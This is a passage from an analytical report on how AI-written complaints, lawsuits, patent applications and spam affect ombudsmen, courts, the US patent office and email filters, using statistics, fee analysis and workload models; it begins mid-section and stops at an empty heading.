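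But most of those cases were complaints that the office could not investigate. For inquiries alone, the clearance rate fell from 103% to 82%. Part of that drop is due to timing, because an inquiry opened in the autumn normally ends the following year. Timing doesn't easily explain why the office closed fewer inquiries than before, though. Sorting misdirected complaints may have taken staff away from investigations. The shorter average is weak evidence against this, since it covers only completed inquiries and can fall while difficult ones stay open.

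In October 2025 the office stopped registering complaints that arrived by email. It now replies with a standard message that explains what it can investigate and directs people to an online form. Complaints outside its remit made up about 67% of the total from January to October, but 47% in the last two months of the year. If the number of complaints within its remit stayed the same, the office now registers about 62 complaints for every 100 it would have registered before. A lasting reduction of that size would cancel the 54% rise.

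Two months is a short test, and some people with valid complaints may have given up after receiving the standard message. The office redirected 459 emails in 2025 but doesn't report how many of the senders then used the form. It offers other arrangements for people who can't use the form.

### Australian banks and German benefits

The Australian Financial Complaints Authority (AFCA) settles disputes between consumers and financial firms. It received over 30,000 complaints in the first quarter of 2026, up 23% on a year earlier, according to Capital Brief's *AI slop is clogging up Australia’s financial complaints system* (2026). A spokesperson said that AI-written complaints can contain irrelevant or inaccurate material and legal arguments that don't apply in Australia, which staff must work through to find the real issue. *Insurance complaints written by AI are slowing down resolutions* (Wood,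 2026) describes the same problem in Australian insurance.

AFCA blames AI for slowing its work, but it mostly attributes the number of complaints to other causes. It received 119,949 complaints in the year to June 2026, an increase of over 19%. Its chief executive linked the increase to the cost of living (SMS Magazine, *AFCA complaints hit new record*, 2026). AFCA has also pointed to poor customer support at banks and lenders (Tchetchenian, *AFCA reveals pressures behind banking and finance complaints surge*, 2026).

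The breakdown in Martin (2026), in *FBAA*, fits those explanations fairly well. Banking and finance complaints rose 23% to 66,971, which accounts for about two-thirds of the overall increase. Investment complaints rose 56% to 6,542, largely because two funds collapsed, but they account for only about an eighth of the overall increase. AI could still have helped many of these people complain. Hardship gives a borrower a reason to complain and a chatbot makes it easier to do so, so both can contribute to the same complaint.

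The evidence from Germany is thinner. According to Schmitz and colleagues, some social courts reported a 55% rise in cases in 2025 and attributed most of it to AI-generated claims, but the federal justice ministry says it has no reliable data. The courts that reported a rise are likely to be those with the sharpest increases, so 55% is a poor guide to the national rise.

A rise that large would not require many more people to dispute their benefits. Before suing, a claimant must normally file an objection with the agency that made the decision. Job centres, which pay basic income support to jobseekers, decided 476,728 objections in 2025 and left the original decision unchanged in 329,515 of them. If the share of unsuccessful claimants who sued rose from 10% one year to 15.5% the next, lawsuits would rise by 55% even if the number of unsuccessful objections stayed the same. A chatbot that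 turns a rejection letter into a court claim could easily have that effect.

### How many of the extra complaints are justified?

Job centres changed their decision in the other 147,213 cases, or 31%. Some of those claimants may only have supplied a missing document, but many objections evidently had merit. The 31% is an average over all objections, so to judge the ones AI added, we would need to know how the number of successful objections changed as the total grew. If the success rate stayed at 31% as the total rose, the extra objections were as well founded as the rest.

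The European Ombudsman handled 1,226 more complaints in 2025 than in 2024, and 860 of the additional complaints were outside its remit. Inquiries based on complaints rose by only 69, from 411 to 480. About 6% of the additional complaints therefore led to an inquiry, compared with 18% of all complaints in 2024.

That office evidently couldn't use most of the additional complaints, but the people who sent them may still have had real grievances. In 2025 it gave advice on 2,008 complaints or transferred them to another body. A chatbot may, for example, send someone with a strong case against their local council to the wrong office. Better advice from chatbots would remove much of this work without stopping anyone from complaining.

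Britain's equivalent of AFCA, the Financial Ombudsman Service, has seen little decline in the quality of complaints that people bring themselves. The Financial Ombudsman Service (2025) upheld about 37% of them in 2024/25, down from 38% the year before. For complaints brought by professional representatives, such as claims companies, the share fell from 31% to 27%. The mix of complaints changed a lot that year, with those about motor hire purchase more than tripling, so the decline can't be attributed to AI. Still, the figures suggest that an overseer worried about weak complaints should look at firms that file in bulk before it looks at individuals.

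Where an agency makes many mistakes, extra complaints may also be the only way to find them. Schmitz and colleagues report no evidence that German claimants have become more likely to win, but if more people complain and the success rate stays the same, more people would have a wrong decision corrected. Job centres could reduce their workload by getting more decisions right the first time, since each of the 147,213 successful objections required someone to look at the case twice.

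### Why a cap on complaints can fail

Workload depends on both the number of complaints and the work each one takes. If a few people send too many, limiting how many each person may send addresses only the number. The Financial Ombudsman Service (2026) reports that in the most extreme examples from Britain, representatives answered a provisional decision of six to eight pages with about 200 pages containing multiple errors. Some letters in the German social court cases ran to over 4,000 pages.

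Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, works out what happens when submissions become both more numerous and more demanding. Suppose their number grows by a fraction v each year and the work in each by a fraction l. Workload then grows by a factor of (1 + v)(1 + l) a year. If capacity is fixed and starts at s times the workload, the office runs out of capacity after

years = ln(s) / ln((1 + v)(1 + l)).

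A cap sets v to zero but does not reduce l and may increase it, because people limited to one complaint have a reason to put everything in it. The table applies the formula to a hypothetical office that starts with half its capacity idle (s = 2).

| | Growth in number | Growth in work per complaint | Years until the office is full |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 20% | 10% | 2.5 |
| Cap, complaints lengthen as before | 0% | 10% | 7.3 |
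| Cap, people put more into each complaint | 0% | 25% | 3.1 |
| Cap, work per complaint stays the same | 0% | 0% | Never |

Doubling the staff without a cap would gain only another two and a half years. The cap would gain more time than that if complaints lengthen at the old rate, but hardly any if people respond by writing much more.

Naito also ran 100,000 simulations with growth rates drawn at random, from 10 to 27% a year for the number of submissions and 10 to 40% for the work each required. The median office was overloaded after five years whether it only added staff or also capped submissions. When the work per submission did not grow, the cap prevented overload for all 30 years simulated. The simulations were somewhat biased against caps, because they let the number of submissions double before the cap took effect and assumed that running it would divert money from hiring.

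Naito makes clear that these results rest on assumptions rather than measurements. Nobody has established how fast the work per submission is growing, and it can't compound forever, because staff will eventually skim a 4,000-page letter or refuse to read it. Capacity may also grow faster than Naito assumes. Hiring adds a roughly fixed number of staff each year, but AI tools that keep improving could make capacity compound too, and an office whose capacity grows as fast as its workload never runs out of capacity.

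The natural next step is to limit the length of submissions as well as their number, but people can adapt to that too. When the European Patent Office began charging for extra claims, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the breadth of their protection. A chatbot can compress 30 pages into ten dense ones within seconds. Naito therefore proposes a score that combines several countable features, such as pages and attachments, each compared with a typical submission from before AI. Submissions with high scores would face extra hurdles. In the median simulation, this gains only about three more years, and the advantage disappears in most runs if people learn to evade the score within about six years.

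For complaint bodies, a short form with specific questions may work better than a page limit. Both reduce what staff have to read, but the form also prompts people for the facts staff need, which a shorter letter might leave out.

### What the agencies' own AI has done

Governments introduced AI tools in response to 21 of the 84 suspected floods (25%), more often than they added friction (14 cases, 17%) or redesigned the service (13 cases, 15%). Most of the tools handle one step, such as sorting public comments by sentiment or spotting fake medical certificates in Brazilian disability claims. Schmitz and colleagues did not measure whether any of the tools worked.

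The Financial Ombudsman Service wants AI to help its staff find the central issue in a case sooner. In *Embracing AI’s transformational impact on consumer complaints*, Harris (2026), the service's chief operating officer, promises that people will still make the decisions but gives no figure for time saved. The service's submission to a government-backed review of AI in finance doesn't give one either.

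Consumers' use of AI has added work at several stages. An investigator first sends both sides an assessment, and either side can then ask an ombudsman for a final decision. In a small sample, AI had probably contributed to up to 35% of replies to these assessments. AI made some replies clearer, but others cited invented laws or past decisions, which staff had to check. The service also found that heavy use of AI in some types of case made people less willing to compromise, so more disputes went on to an ombudsman, which adds work even if the number of complaints stays the same.

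The service resolved 227,445 complaints in 2024/25 and a little over 220,000 the following year, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year* (2026). Its tools have not visibly increased output. They may still have saved time, because the mix of cases changed and staff may have had more to read in each one, but only handling times for similar cases could show that.

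The European Ombudsman can't yet use AI where its workload has grown most, in sorting out inadmissible and misdirected complaints. The office is testing GPT@EC, a text generator that the European Commission developed, for tasks such as summarising documents, researching law and improving drafts. Staff may not use it to decide whether a complaint is admissible or which complaints to handle first. Inquiry times fell from 168 to 150 days, but this isn't good evidence that the pilot helped, because the office doesn't attribute the fall to AI and closed fewer inquiries.

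The restriction addresses a serious concern by protecting people from having a machine reject their complaint. A limited use of AI would carry less risk. For example, AI could flag complaints that appear to be about a national authority, and staff could confirm each one before replying. The office could test this on complaints it has already sorted and count how many valid ones the system would have turned away.

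### Whether friction is enough

Schmitz and colleagues expect barriers such as fees, identity checks and limits to stop most surges, mainly because such barriers worked in earlier ones. They found only moderate strain so far. The European Ombudsman's online form supports their expectation, since a modest hurdle appears to have removed more than half of the misdirected complaints.

Their own cases give less support for friction. They say the responses so far appear effective, but they did not measure the results. One example is the return of fees for freedom-of-information requests in Australia, though elsewhere they say only that the government has considered bringing them back. Friction also does little to reduce length, as they acknowledge, and in 34 of the 84 cases only complexity grew.

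A fee can still offset longer complaints by deterring enough people. If each complaint takes 20% more work, the office must receive about 17% fewer complaints to keep its total workload the same. If each takes twice the work, it must receive half as many. Friction could therefore keep most offices running, but it would have to deter more people as complaints get longer.

Britain's experience is a partial test of whether a fee reduces complaints. Since April 2025 the Financial Ombudsman Service has charged professional representatives £250 for most cases, reduced to £75 if the complaint succeeds, while consumers who complain themselves pay nothing. Complaints about credit cards fell from 60,400 in 2024/25 to 22,800 the next year, and those about motor hire purchase fell from 76,200 to 37,700. Complaints about current accounts fell only 9%.

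The fee can't explain all of the decline. Credit card complaints had already dropped from 22,400 in July to September 2024 to 9,200 in January to March 2025, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service (2025) and its earlier figures. Plans for a motor finance compensation scheme also gave car buyers a reason to wait. But the overall decline shows that a complaint body's workload can shrink while more people use AI to write.

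### Who is shut out when fees return

A fee deters people who stand to gain little, whether or not they are right. Suppose a German job centre charged €20 for an objection. Someone disputing €50 with the average 31% chance of success could expect to gain €15.50, so objecting would not be worth the fee. Someone with a 1% chance of winning €10,000 could expect €100 and would go ahead, despite having the weaker case.

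Refunding the fee to those who win helps. The person disputing €50 would then expect to lose €13.80 in fees, less than the expected gain, and would object. Someone disputing the same amount with only a 10% chance of winning would expect to gain €5 and lose €18, and would not object. But a claimant living on basic income support may not have €20 to pay upfront while waiting for an answer. In many countries, agencies are not allowed to charge for welfare applications.

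Naito considers requiring people to spend time instead of money, since everyone has the same number of hours. Under this scheme, a person with an unusually demanding submission would have to wait two hours or more, depending on the submission's complexity, at an office that checks identity. A submission with eight times the permitted score would require 16 hours. People with disabilities, those who live far away and those who lose pay when they miss work would suffer most, while a firm could hire someone to wait. Naito presents the scheme as proof that friction need not depend on money and does not recommend adopting it.

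Restrictions aimed at businesses that file in bulk do less harm to access. A Dutch reform stopped intermediaries from collecting fees on certain requests about property tax valuations but left homeowners free to object. Verified digital identities would let agencies limit how many submissions each person makes without charging anyone, though people without one would need another way to file.

Another problem with fees for information requests is that the agency collecting the fee is the one requesters are trying to check. In Australia, opposition and independent politicians attacked the proposed changes as undemocratic. A fee would reduce AI-generated requests, but it would also deter residents investigating a local decision and reporters with small budgets. An independent body that could waive the fee would limit the harm, provided asking for a waiver took less effort than making the request.

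## Patent offices: faster searches and a flood that has not arrived

Patent offices routinely charge fees that would shut people out of a complaints service. The US Patent and Trademark Office charges a large company $2,000 to file an ordinary application and have it examined, while an individual who qualifies for the biggest discount pays $400, according to the office's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Submission* (2026).

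US patent applications are growing by only about 2% a year, even though they still seem like an obvious use for generative AI. An application is a long technical document in a fixed format, and attorneys charge a lot to write one. The US patent office's backlog has started to fall, but AI may have had little to do with it.

### What an examiner does

A patent application describes an invention and ends with numbered claims, which define what the patent would cover. An examiner reads the claims and searches for prior art, meaning earlier patents, articles and products that might show the invention is old or obvious. The examiner then sends the applicant an office action, a letter that accepts or rejects each claim and explains why.

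Suppose someone applies for a patent covering any bicycle lock that opens by phone. The examiner finds an older patent on a phone-operated padlock and rejects the claim as obvious. The applicant can argue that a bicycle lock is different, or narrow the claim to a lock that draws its power from the turning wheel. The examiner then either allows the patent or rejects the claim again. After a final rejection, the applicant can give up, appeal or pay for another round, known as continued examination. A large company pays $1,500 for the first such round and $2,860 for each one after that.

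### The tools

Most of the AI at the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office helps with the search. The office's director told Congress that examiners got their first AI search tool in 2021 and a second, Similarity Search, in 2022 (Squires, 2026, *Oversight of the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office*). In July 2025 the office made AI search mandatory for every application.

Similarity Search compares the text of an application with earlier documents and ranks the closest matches. It ignores the drawings, as the law firm OBWB points out in *AI Use at the USPTO*, although in mechanical inventions the drawings often explain more than the words. DesignVision, introduced in summer 2025, searches by image, but only for design patents, which protect how a product looks. In 2026 the office was looking for a broader image-search tool. Aaron Capron, a former examiner quoted in FedScoop's *USPTO seeking AI-driven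 image search tool for patent examiners*, said some language models have trouble with patent figures.

SCOUT, the office's generative AI tool, lets staff choose among several companies' language models. Examiners can use it to summarise applications. It can also check whether an application describes the invention clearly and fully enough, but according to OBWB, only administrative staff have that feature so far.

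The ASAP! pilot, which began in October 2025, sent applicants an AI-generated list of up to ten relevant documents before an examiner looked at the case. An applicant who saw the padlock patent on the list could narrow the claim at once or drop the application, which would save the examiner a round of letters. The idea is attractive because it reduces the office's workload instead of adding to its capacity. The office wanted at least 3,200 applications, but OBWB counts 169 requests to join, of which the office granted 76. In April, the USPTO (2026) extended the deadline to June 2026 to gather more evidence.

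None of this shows how much time the tools save. As examples of greater efficiency, Squires told Congress that the office relies less on contractors and that examiners cite foreign prior art more often. The second improves quality but may take more time, because someone has to read the additional documents. OBWB also reports an apparent surge in rejections that combine five or more earlier documents to argue that an invention is obvious. It suspects that examiners are relying too heavily on the ranked lists, but calls the evidence anecdotal.

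Even a very good search tool would only modestly speed up an examiner's work. If searching takes 30% of an examiner's time and AI doubles its speed, the examiner works about 1.18 times as fast overall. Larger gains would have to come from settling cases in fewer rounds. Barry Schindler, the acting commissioner for patents, said AI agents could shorten the review to one year "because you can pick up the phone and have conversations" (Graham, 2026, *USPTO looks to AI agents to ease examiner workloads*). That is still a hope, and the current wait is well over two years.

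### Why the backlog is falling

The number of applications that no examiner had yet acted on grew by 45% between 2020 and January 2025, according to AGA (2026), an association for government accountants. Similarity Search was available for more than two of those years. The table adds later figures from Squires, from a USPTO press release (2026), and from *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office*, a November 2026 report by GAO, Congress's auditor.

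| Date | Unexamined applications |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 576,103 |
| January 2025 | 837,928 |
| End of September 2025 | 788,229 |
| 6 April 2026 | 776,995 |
| August 2026 | about 756,000 |
| Target for end of September 2026 | about 688,000 |

In August the office's backlog was still about 68,000 applications above a target due in weeks. But this was better than expected two years earlier, when IPWatchdog's *Vidal Addresses USPTO’s ‘Inherited Backlog’* (2024) reported an official forecast that the backlog would reach 820,200 by fiscal 2026.

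The office received 475,202 new applications in the year to September 2025, up 2.0%, so a fall in filings can't explain the improvement. It expected the same growth the following year.

The backlog also shrank more slowly after AI search had become mandatory. It fell by about 6,000 a month between January and September 2025, and by about 3,000 a month from then until August 2026. Part of the slowdown is seasonal, since examiners get through more work between April and September. But even from April to August 2026, the backlog fell by only 4,000 to 5,000 a month.

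According to GAO, the office tried to cut the backlog by requiring examiners to review more applications, reducing their training and expanding AI search. The first two would raise output even if AI search had no effect. The office also pays for overtime and production bonuses, budgeting about $239 million for them in fiscal 2027, or 8% of its planned spending on patent examination.

Hiring has probably contributed less so far. The budget for fiscal 2026 allowed for 3.6% more staff time in patent examining, and new examiners need training before they can help much. Experienced examiners are also leaving faster. GAO found that annual attrition rose from 2.9% in fiscal 2020 to 7.6% in fiscal 2025 and was still 7.6% in August 2026. At that rate, GAO expects the office to remain short of its longer-term goal of fewer than 599,000 unexamined applications until at least 2031.

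The office's forecasts also seem to depend more on hiring examiners than on software. With the extra money it requested, nearly all of it for new examiners, the average wait for a first office action would fall to 12.7 months by 2031. Without it, the wait would dip to 18.3 months in 2028 and then climb to 22.4 months, even though the office plans to keep adding AI tools.

Another possibility is that examiners are saving time by allowing more patents. An application leaves the unexamined pile at the first office action whether the examiner allows or rejects it, but allowing it takes less writing. The number of patents issued was flat, at 327,405 in fiscal 2024 and 325,381 in fiscal 2025, so leniency doesn't explain why the pile shrank in 2025. The office expected to issue 12% more in fiscal 2026, but examining more applications would itself produce some increase, so the number issued doesn't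 show whether examiners have become more lenient.

Design patents offer the most encouraging evidence for AI. USPTO's *Strong progress continues on design patent examination* (2026) reports that the design backlog fell 28% between January 2025 and May 2026, to 62,166, while the main backlog fell about 7%. The wait for a first action dropped from 16.9 months to 14 within the fiscal year. Examiners use the AI tool DesignVision in every search, and comparing images is probably a larger part of their work than searching is for examiners of other patents. Design filing fees for fiscal 2025 were above plan for both large and small applicants, so demand had not collapsed. However, the backlog had begun to fall before the tool arrived, and the office has not compared examiners with and without it.

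### Work that moves down the line

The ratio of first actions to new applications gives an estimate of how far the office has gained ground. Between 2020 and January 2025, the backlog grew by about 65,000 a year. If filings stayed near their 2024 level of 466,000 a year throughout, examiners issued about 86 first actions for every 100 new applications. If filings from October 2025 to August 2026 matched the office's forecast, examiners issued about 107 for every 100, so the ratio rose by about a quarter.

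This would be a net capacity ratio of about 1.25 if a first action completed the examination. But the average wait for a final decision rose 11% between January 2025 and August 2026, according to GAO. Squires put the wait at 26.2 months in January 2025, so it is now about 29 months, above the 28.1 he had given as the ceiling for the year.

The office reasonably attributes some of this increase to its instruction that examiners take the 80,000 oldest applications first. The average counts only finished cases, so it rises when examiners finish old ones. If an office finishes one case that has waited ten months and another that has waited 50, its average is 30 months. If it had finished only the newer case, the average would have been ten. The increase should reverse once the oldest cases are gone.

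But requests for continued examination "have ballooned", according to Law360's *USPTO Is Seeing A Rise In Continued Examination Requests*. In April 2026 the office had expected them to grow by only 2.1% for the year. The article links the rise partly to the office's success in cutting the backlog. That makes sense, because more first actions lead to more final rejections some months later, and some rejected applicants pay for another round. Faster work at one stage has sent more cases to the next, as in Brazil, where appeals courts fell behind while trial courts caught up.

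### Filings, publications and the missing flood

The data company IFI Claims reported a 9% fall in US patent applications in 2025 and the office reported a 2% increase, but they count applications at different times. The office counts them when they arrive, and IFI Claims counts them when the office publishes them, normally 18 months after the earliest filing for the invention. The IFI Claims figure for 2025 therefore mostly reflects inventions from 2023 and 2024, so the office's figures are the better guide to whether AI has brought a surge.

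European totals show no clear surge either, but a surge would take time to appear in them because many applications reach the European Patent Office through an international route that allows up to 31 months from the first filing.

In Australia, provisional patent applications rose 58% in 2025, to 6,867, according to IP Australia's *Provisional patents and early-stage innovation* (2026). A provisional application is the cheapest way into the patent system, costing A$100, and it reserves a filing date for 12 months while the inventor decides whether to submit a full application. Examiners do not assess it. The share of applicants without an attorney rose from 27% to 52%, and the share who had never filed before rose from about 42% in the previous four years to 63%.

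Patentology's *Are Patent Offices Being Inundated with Low-Quality AI-Generated ‘Slopplications’?* (2025) separates applicants who filed for themselves from those who used an attorney. Its figures cover January to October of each year.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional, self-filed | 993 | 2,563 | +158% |
| Provisional, through an attorney | 2,456 | 2,416 | −2% |
| Full, self-filed | 373 | 559 | +50% |
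| Full, through an attorney | 24,238 | 21,600 | −11% |

Mark Summerfield, who writes the blog, can think of no plausible cause for the jump except generative AI. AI is probably the main cause, as he says, because self-filings had been stable for years and attorneys' filings did not change. One person filed 48 applications in the ten months. Several of the most frequent individual filers covered an odd mix of subjects, sometimes combining AI with quantum technology.

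The USPTO's fee receipts suggest something similar is happening in the United States. Applicants with low incomes and few earlier filings, whom the office calls micro entities, pay a discounted $65 for a provisional application. In fiscal 2025 they paid $2.7 million in these fees, which means at least 41,000 applications. That was 92% more than the office had planned. Their basic fees for full applications were only 9% above plan, and large companies' fees for provisional applications were almost exactly as planned. A plan is a weaker baseline than the previous year's receipts, and some applicants falsely claim the discount. Still, it would be surprising if the forecasters had been so wrong only where AI was most likely to matter.

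Provisional applications from Australian self-filers have more than doubled, but this surge has so far created hardly any work for examiners, because they do not examine them.

### Why full applications have not surged

Delay in the data explains why published applications show no surge, but not why the USPTO's own count of new filings shows none. That count could still rise, because people who filed a provisional application in late 2025 have until late 2026 to follow it with a full one, but past behaviour suggests that few will. In 2017 Summerfield found that over 90% of self-filed Australian provisional applications led to nothing further. If a tenth of the roughly 20,000 unplanned US provisional applications became full applications, they would add 2,000 to a total of about 475,000, or 0.4%.

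Price is another possible explanation. The surge came where filing costs $65 or A$100, while a full US application costs a micro entity about $400. But that is still little compared with an attorney's bill, and USPTO's *UAIA Fee Study Effect on Patenting* found that cutting fees for small applicants did little to bring in newcomers. The study suggests that the complexity of the process and the cost of attorneys may deter them more.

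AI reduces both of those obstacles, which helps explain why newcomers have rushed to file provisional applications. A full application is harder because it needs claims that can survive an examiner's search. The applicant then waits nearly two years on average for the first office action and must answer the examiner's objections. A chatbot can help with the answers, but people who have paid $65 to reserve a filing date may decide their idea isn't worth the trouble.

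For companies, a better explanation is that drafting makes up a small share of a patent's cost. A large company that keeps a US patent for its full term pays $17,760 in fees: $2,000 to file, $1,290 when the office issues the patent and $14,470 for later renewals. If it also pays an attorney $10,000 to draft the application and $8,000 to answer the examiner, AI that halves the drafting bill would cut the total cost by only 14%. The company also needs an invention, which AI that only writes applications does not supply.

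This argument is weaker for a company that plans to abandon most of its applications. The company in the example spends $12,000 by the day it files. AI would have saved it $5,000 of that, more than a third of the cost of filing a second application. Companies that want many cheap applications, for instance to surround a rival's product, therefore have much more to gain from AI than companies that want a few good patents.

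### SoftBank

One company may already be filing on that scale. SoftBank, the Japanese technology group, has nearly 3,000 patent families on generative AI (a family is all the applications, in any country, that cover the same invention). Summerfield relays a report that SoftBank's filings in Japan have reached about five times those of second-place Canon, and that AI is likely to be a factor.

The 3,000 families are patents about AI, but that doesn't show they were written with AI. A company that invests heavily in AI would file more AI patents even if its attorneys drafted every application without it. A jump in SoftBank's filings on unrelated subjects, or in the number of applications per named inventor, would be better evidence of AI drafting.

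If AI does explain the increase, other companies may have to respond. Firms in the same industry often use their patents to bargain with each other, so the value of a portfolio depends partly on the size of a rival's. Summerfield expects experienced companies to strain patent offices more than self-filers will, by using AI to produce thickets of applications around one core invention.

Japanese examiners would not feel the full effect of thousands of additional applications at once, because applicants have up to three years after filing to request examination. Many companies never request examination of some of their applications, which would spare examiners part of the work.

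### Charging for length and lateness

Patent offices can also discourage thickets through fees. In the United States, a company can file a continuation, which reuses the description from an earlier application but makes new claims and keeps the earlier filing date. This lets the company wait to see what a competitor sells and then write claims to cover it. AI makes this easier, because a language model can generate many sets of claims from the existing description.

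Since January 2025 the USPTO has charged large companies $2,700 for each continuation filed more than six years after the earliest date it relies on, and $4,000 after nine years. Applicants paid $42.5 million in these fees in fiscal 2025, 32% less than planned. The fees may have deterred more late continuations than expected. But the office drew up the plan in March 2024, before it had settled the fees, and included other charges that it later dropped. Applicants could also have avoided the fees by filing before they took effect.

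The office now also charges for long lists of references. Applicants must tell examiners about prior art they know of, and some submit hundreds of documents, which can bury the important ones. An applicant who submits more than 50 documents pays $200, and the total rises to $500 above 100 and $800 above 200. These sums are small for a company, but AI has made it almost free to assemble a long list, so even a small charge may make someone ask which documents matter.

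Applicants also pay for length. A large company pays $200 for each claim beyond 20 and $450 for every 50 pages beyond 100. In fiscal 2025, large companies paid 19% less than planned for extra claims and 3% less for extra pages in full applications. These figures show no sign of the growth in length that complaint bodies have seen, and charging by the page is a likely reason. Micro entities, however, paid 51% more than planned for extra claims and three times the planned amount for extra pages in provisional applications, although those page fees came to only $31,518.

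AI-written patent applications can be hard to examine even when they are short. *Towards Automated Quality Assurance of Patent Specifications* (Chai, Wang and Wang, 2025) compared 80 descriptions written by people before ChatGPT with 80 that two AI tools wrote for the same inventions. The AI versions averaged about 4,600 words from one tool and 2,800 from the other, compared with 5,300 for the human ones. People mostly made surface errors such as typos, while the tools more often made structural ones, such as text that didn't match the drawings. An examiner can read past a typo but has to work out what a wrong reference to a drawing means. All three researchers work for Patsnap, which sells patent software. Drafting tools have also improved since the study.

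Applicants' replies to examiners may cause more work than their applications. *PatRe* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as both examiner and applicant on 480 real US cases. The best-performing model, GPT-5-mini, matched the examiner's decision only about half the time. When it wrote the applicant's reply, it addressed 90.5% of the examiner's objections.

These scores are not directly comparable, because addressing an objection is easier than overcoming it, and another AI model graded the replies. Newer models would probably do better at both tasks. But the difference reflects a lasting advantage for applicants. An examiner has to find the right document among millions and judge what it shows, while an applicant gets a list of objections to answer. An applicant with a chatbot can answer every objection with little effort, and the examiner then has to check whether the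 answers are sound.

### Speed and quality

The USPTO says it met all its targets for legally sound decisions while reducing the backlog, but the office itself judges whether its decisions are sound. In a 2025 report, GAO found that supervisors' reviews probably overstate how well examiners perform, and that seven of 14 pilot programmes ended without their outcomes being evaluated. The 2026 report also includes warnings from the examiners' union and former officials that higher quotas and less training could reduce quality. The union has an interest in lower quotas, but its members also know best what they skip when they run out of time.

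Allowance rates, the share of finished applications that become patents, are hard to interpret as a measure of quality because a rise could mean careless examiners or better applications. They also depend on who applies. In January 2026 large companies got patents at twice the rate of micro entities, according to Patently-O's *Large Entities Achieve Double the Patent Allowance Rate of Micro Entities* (2026). If AI brings in more inexperienced applicants, the overall rate could fall even if examiners became more lenient with everyone.

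Challenges to granted patents used to provide a tougher check. A competitor can ask the office's tribunal to cancel a patent, usually with prior art that the examiner missed. But since 2025 the director, rather than the tribunal's judges, has decided which challenges may go ahead. Law360's *USPTO Policies Spur Reps To Float Conditions On Fee Power* reports that several members of Congress are worried about the growing number of refusals. A drop in cancelled patents would now be weak evidence that examiners are doing better work, because fewer patents would face a challenge. Most patents granted in 2026 will not face one for years anyway.

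A more useful check is already possible, because the European Patent Office runs its own searches on many inventions that companies also try to patent in the US. Researchers could randomly sample US patents from before and after July 2025 and count how often European examiners found an earlier document that defeats a claim the US office had allowed. A fall in that share would mean AI search is catching more of what examiners used to miss, while a rise would mean the US office is working faster partly by granting patents it should have refused.

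## Content moderation: platforms against machine-made posts

Platforms have a better chance of keeping up than courts or patent offices because they can deal with most machine-made posts without human work. An email provider can discard a message without telling anyone, and a music service can leave a song out of its recommendations even if nobody there has heard it. A patent examiner, by contrast, has to read every application and explain every rejection.

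### From filter to appeal

When someone uploads a post, the platform's software usually compares it with material the platform has already banned and runs a classifier, a program that estimates how likely the post is to break a rule. The platform acts automatically on posts with very high scores, leaves those with low scores alone and sends some of the rest to human moderators. Users can report posts the software missed, and those whose posts are removed can often appeal.

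The amount of human work depends mostly on the share of posts that the software can't classify confidently. Suppose a platform receives 10 million posts a day, its classifier leaves 1% of them for human review, and a moderator can review 500 a day. The platform needs 200 moderators. If AI doubles the number of posts but a better classifier leaves only 0.5% for review, 200 moderators are still enough. If the number of posts doubles and the share left for review rises to 2% because machine-made posts are harder to judge, the platform needs 800.

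A court can't save work by skipping cases, because its decisions bind people and can take away their money or freedom. A platform decides only what its own service carries, and someone it turns away can usually publish elsewhere. It can also do something milder than delete a post, such as label it, show it to fewer people or refuse to pay for it.

The Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online platforms, requires platforms to give users reasons for removing or demoting their posts and to let them complain free of charge for at least six months. Platforms can't leave those complaints to software alone, so an automatic removal can still create work for people. But they don't have to give reasons when the content is deceptive, commercial and sent in high volumes.

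### Filters against spammers

Email providers have been fighting machine-sent messages since the 1990s, and each improvement in their filters gives spammers a reason to change tactics. Early filters looked for telltale words, so spammers misspelled them. Providers blocked the addresses that spam came from, so spammers began sending it through other people's hijacked computers. When many users mark a message as spam, filters learn to look for similar ones, according to Conversable Economist's *The Economics of Spam* (2012). Spammers can respond by sending many versions of the same message.

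Spam made up 80.2% of all email in 2011, 45.5% in 2021 and 48.6% in 2022, according to Statista figures in Security Boulevard's *Google, Yahoo to Put Tighter Spam Restrictions on Bulk Senders* (2023). The security company Kaspersky (2026) puts the share at 44.99% for 2025. Filters are not the only thing that has reduced spam. Conversable Economist notes that global email traffic fell by a third after a single big spammer was shut down in 2009.

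The two sources may measure spam differently, so the small drop since 2022 means little. The lack of a surge is more interesting. *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* (Shein, 2025) describes a study by the security company Barracuda and two universities, which found that AI was writing 51% of spam by 2025. In complaints and lawsuits, by contrast, making writing easier seems to have brought in many more submissions.

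The likely explanation is that writing was never a large part of a spammer's costs. Around 2012, sending a million emails cost $20 to $50, according to an article copied in dotat.at's *All the Spammers in the World May Only Make $200 Million*. A spammer who paid $50 for a text and sent it to 100 million addresses would have spent at least $2,000 on sending. Getting the text for free would have cut the total by about 2%. Someone complaining to an ombudsman, by contrast, has to write a new letter for each complaint.

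AI has mostly changed the quality of spam. Shein reports that attackers use it to correct their grammar and test versions of a message against each other. Asaf Cidon, a Columbia University professor who worked on the study, is not worried as long as AI-generated spam remains text. But more convincing messages could do more harm even if spam's share of email doesn't rise.

### How much spam gets through

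*New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023) reports that Gmail stops more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware and blocks nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day. If both of Google's figures are right, up to 15 million unwanted messages still reach Gmail inboxes every day. The true number may be higher, because Google can't count spam that neither its filters nor its users recognise.

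Independent tests give similar results for the best commercial filters. Virus Bulletin, which tests security products, sends filters a mix of legitimate email and spam. Some of the spam comes from Project Honey Pot, which collects messages sent to addresses that no real person uses. In June 2026, Bitdefender's filter caught 99.982% of the spam and blocked no legitimate email (Virus Bulletin, 2026).

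Small differences in these percentages matter. In Virus Bulletin's *VBSpam email security comparative review* (2025), Bitdefender caught 99.992% of spam and Coro caught 99.758%, so Bitdefender missed 80 messages in a million and Coro missed about 2,400. Coro also blocked 0.38% of legitimate messages, or about one every five days for someone who receives 50 wanted emails a day.

These results probably make the industry look better than it is. Răileanu and Luca (2026), in *VBSpam email security comparative review*, explain that half of the products in the June test took part privately, with unpublished results. Companies with weak filters have more reason to choose that option. The review also found that threats increasingly hide behind ordinary business workflows. A fake invoice that resembles a real one is harder to catch than an advertisement for pills.

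### What the defence costs

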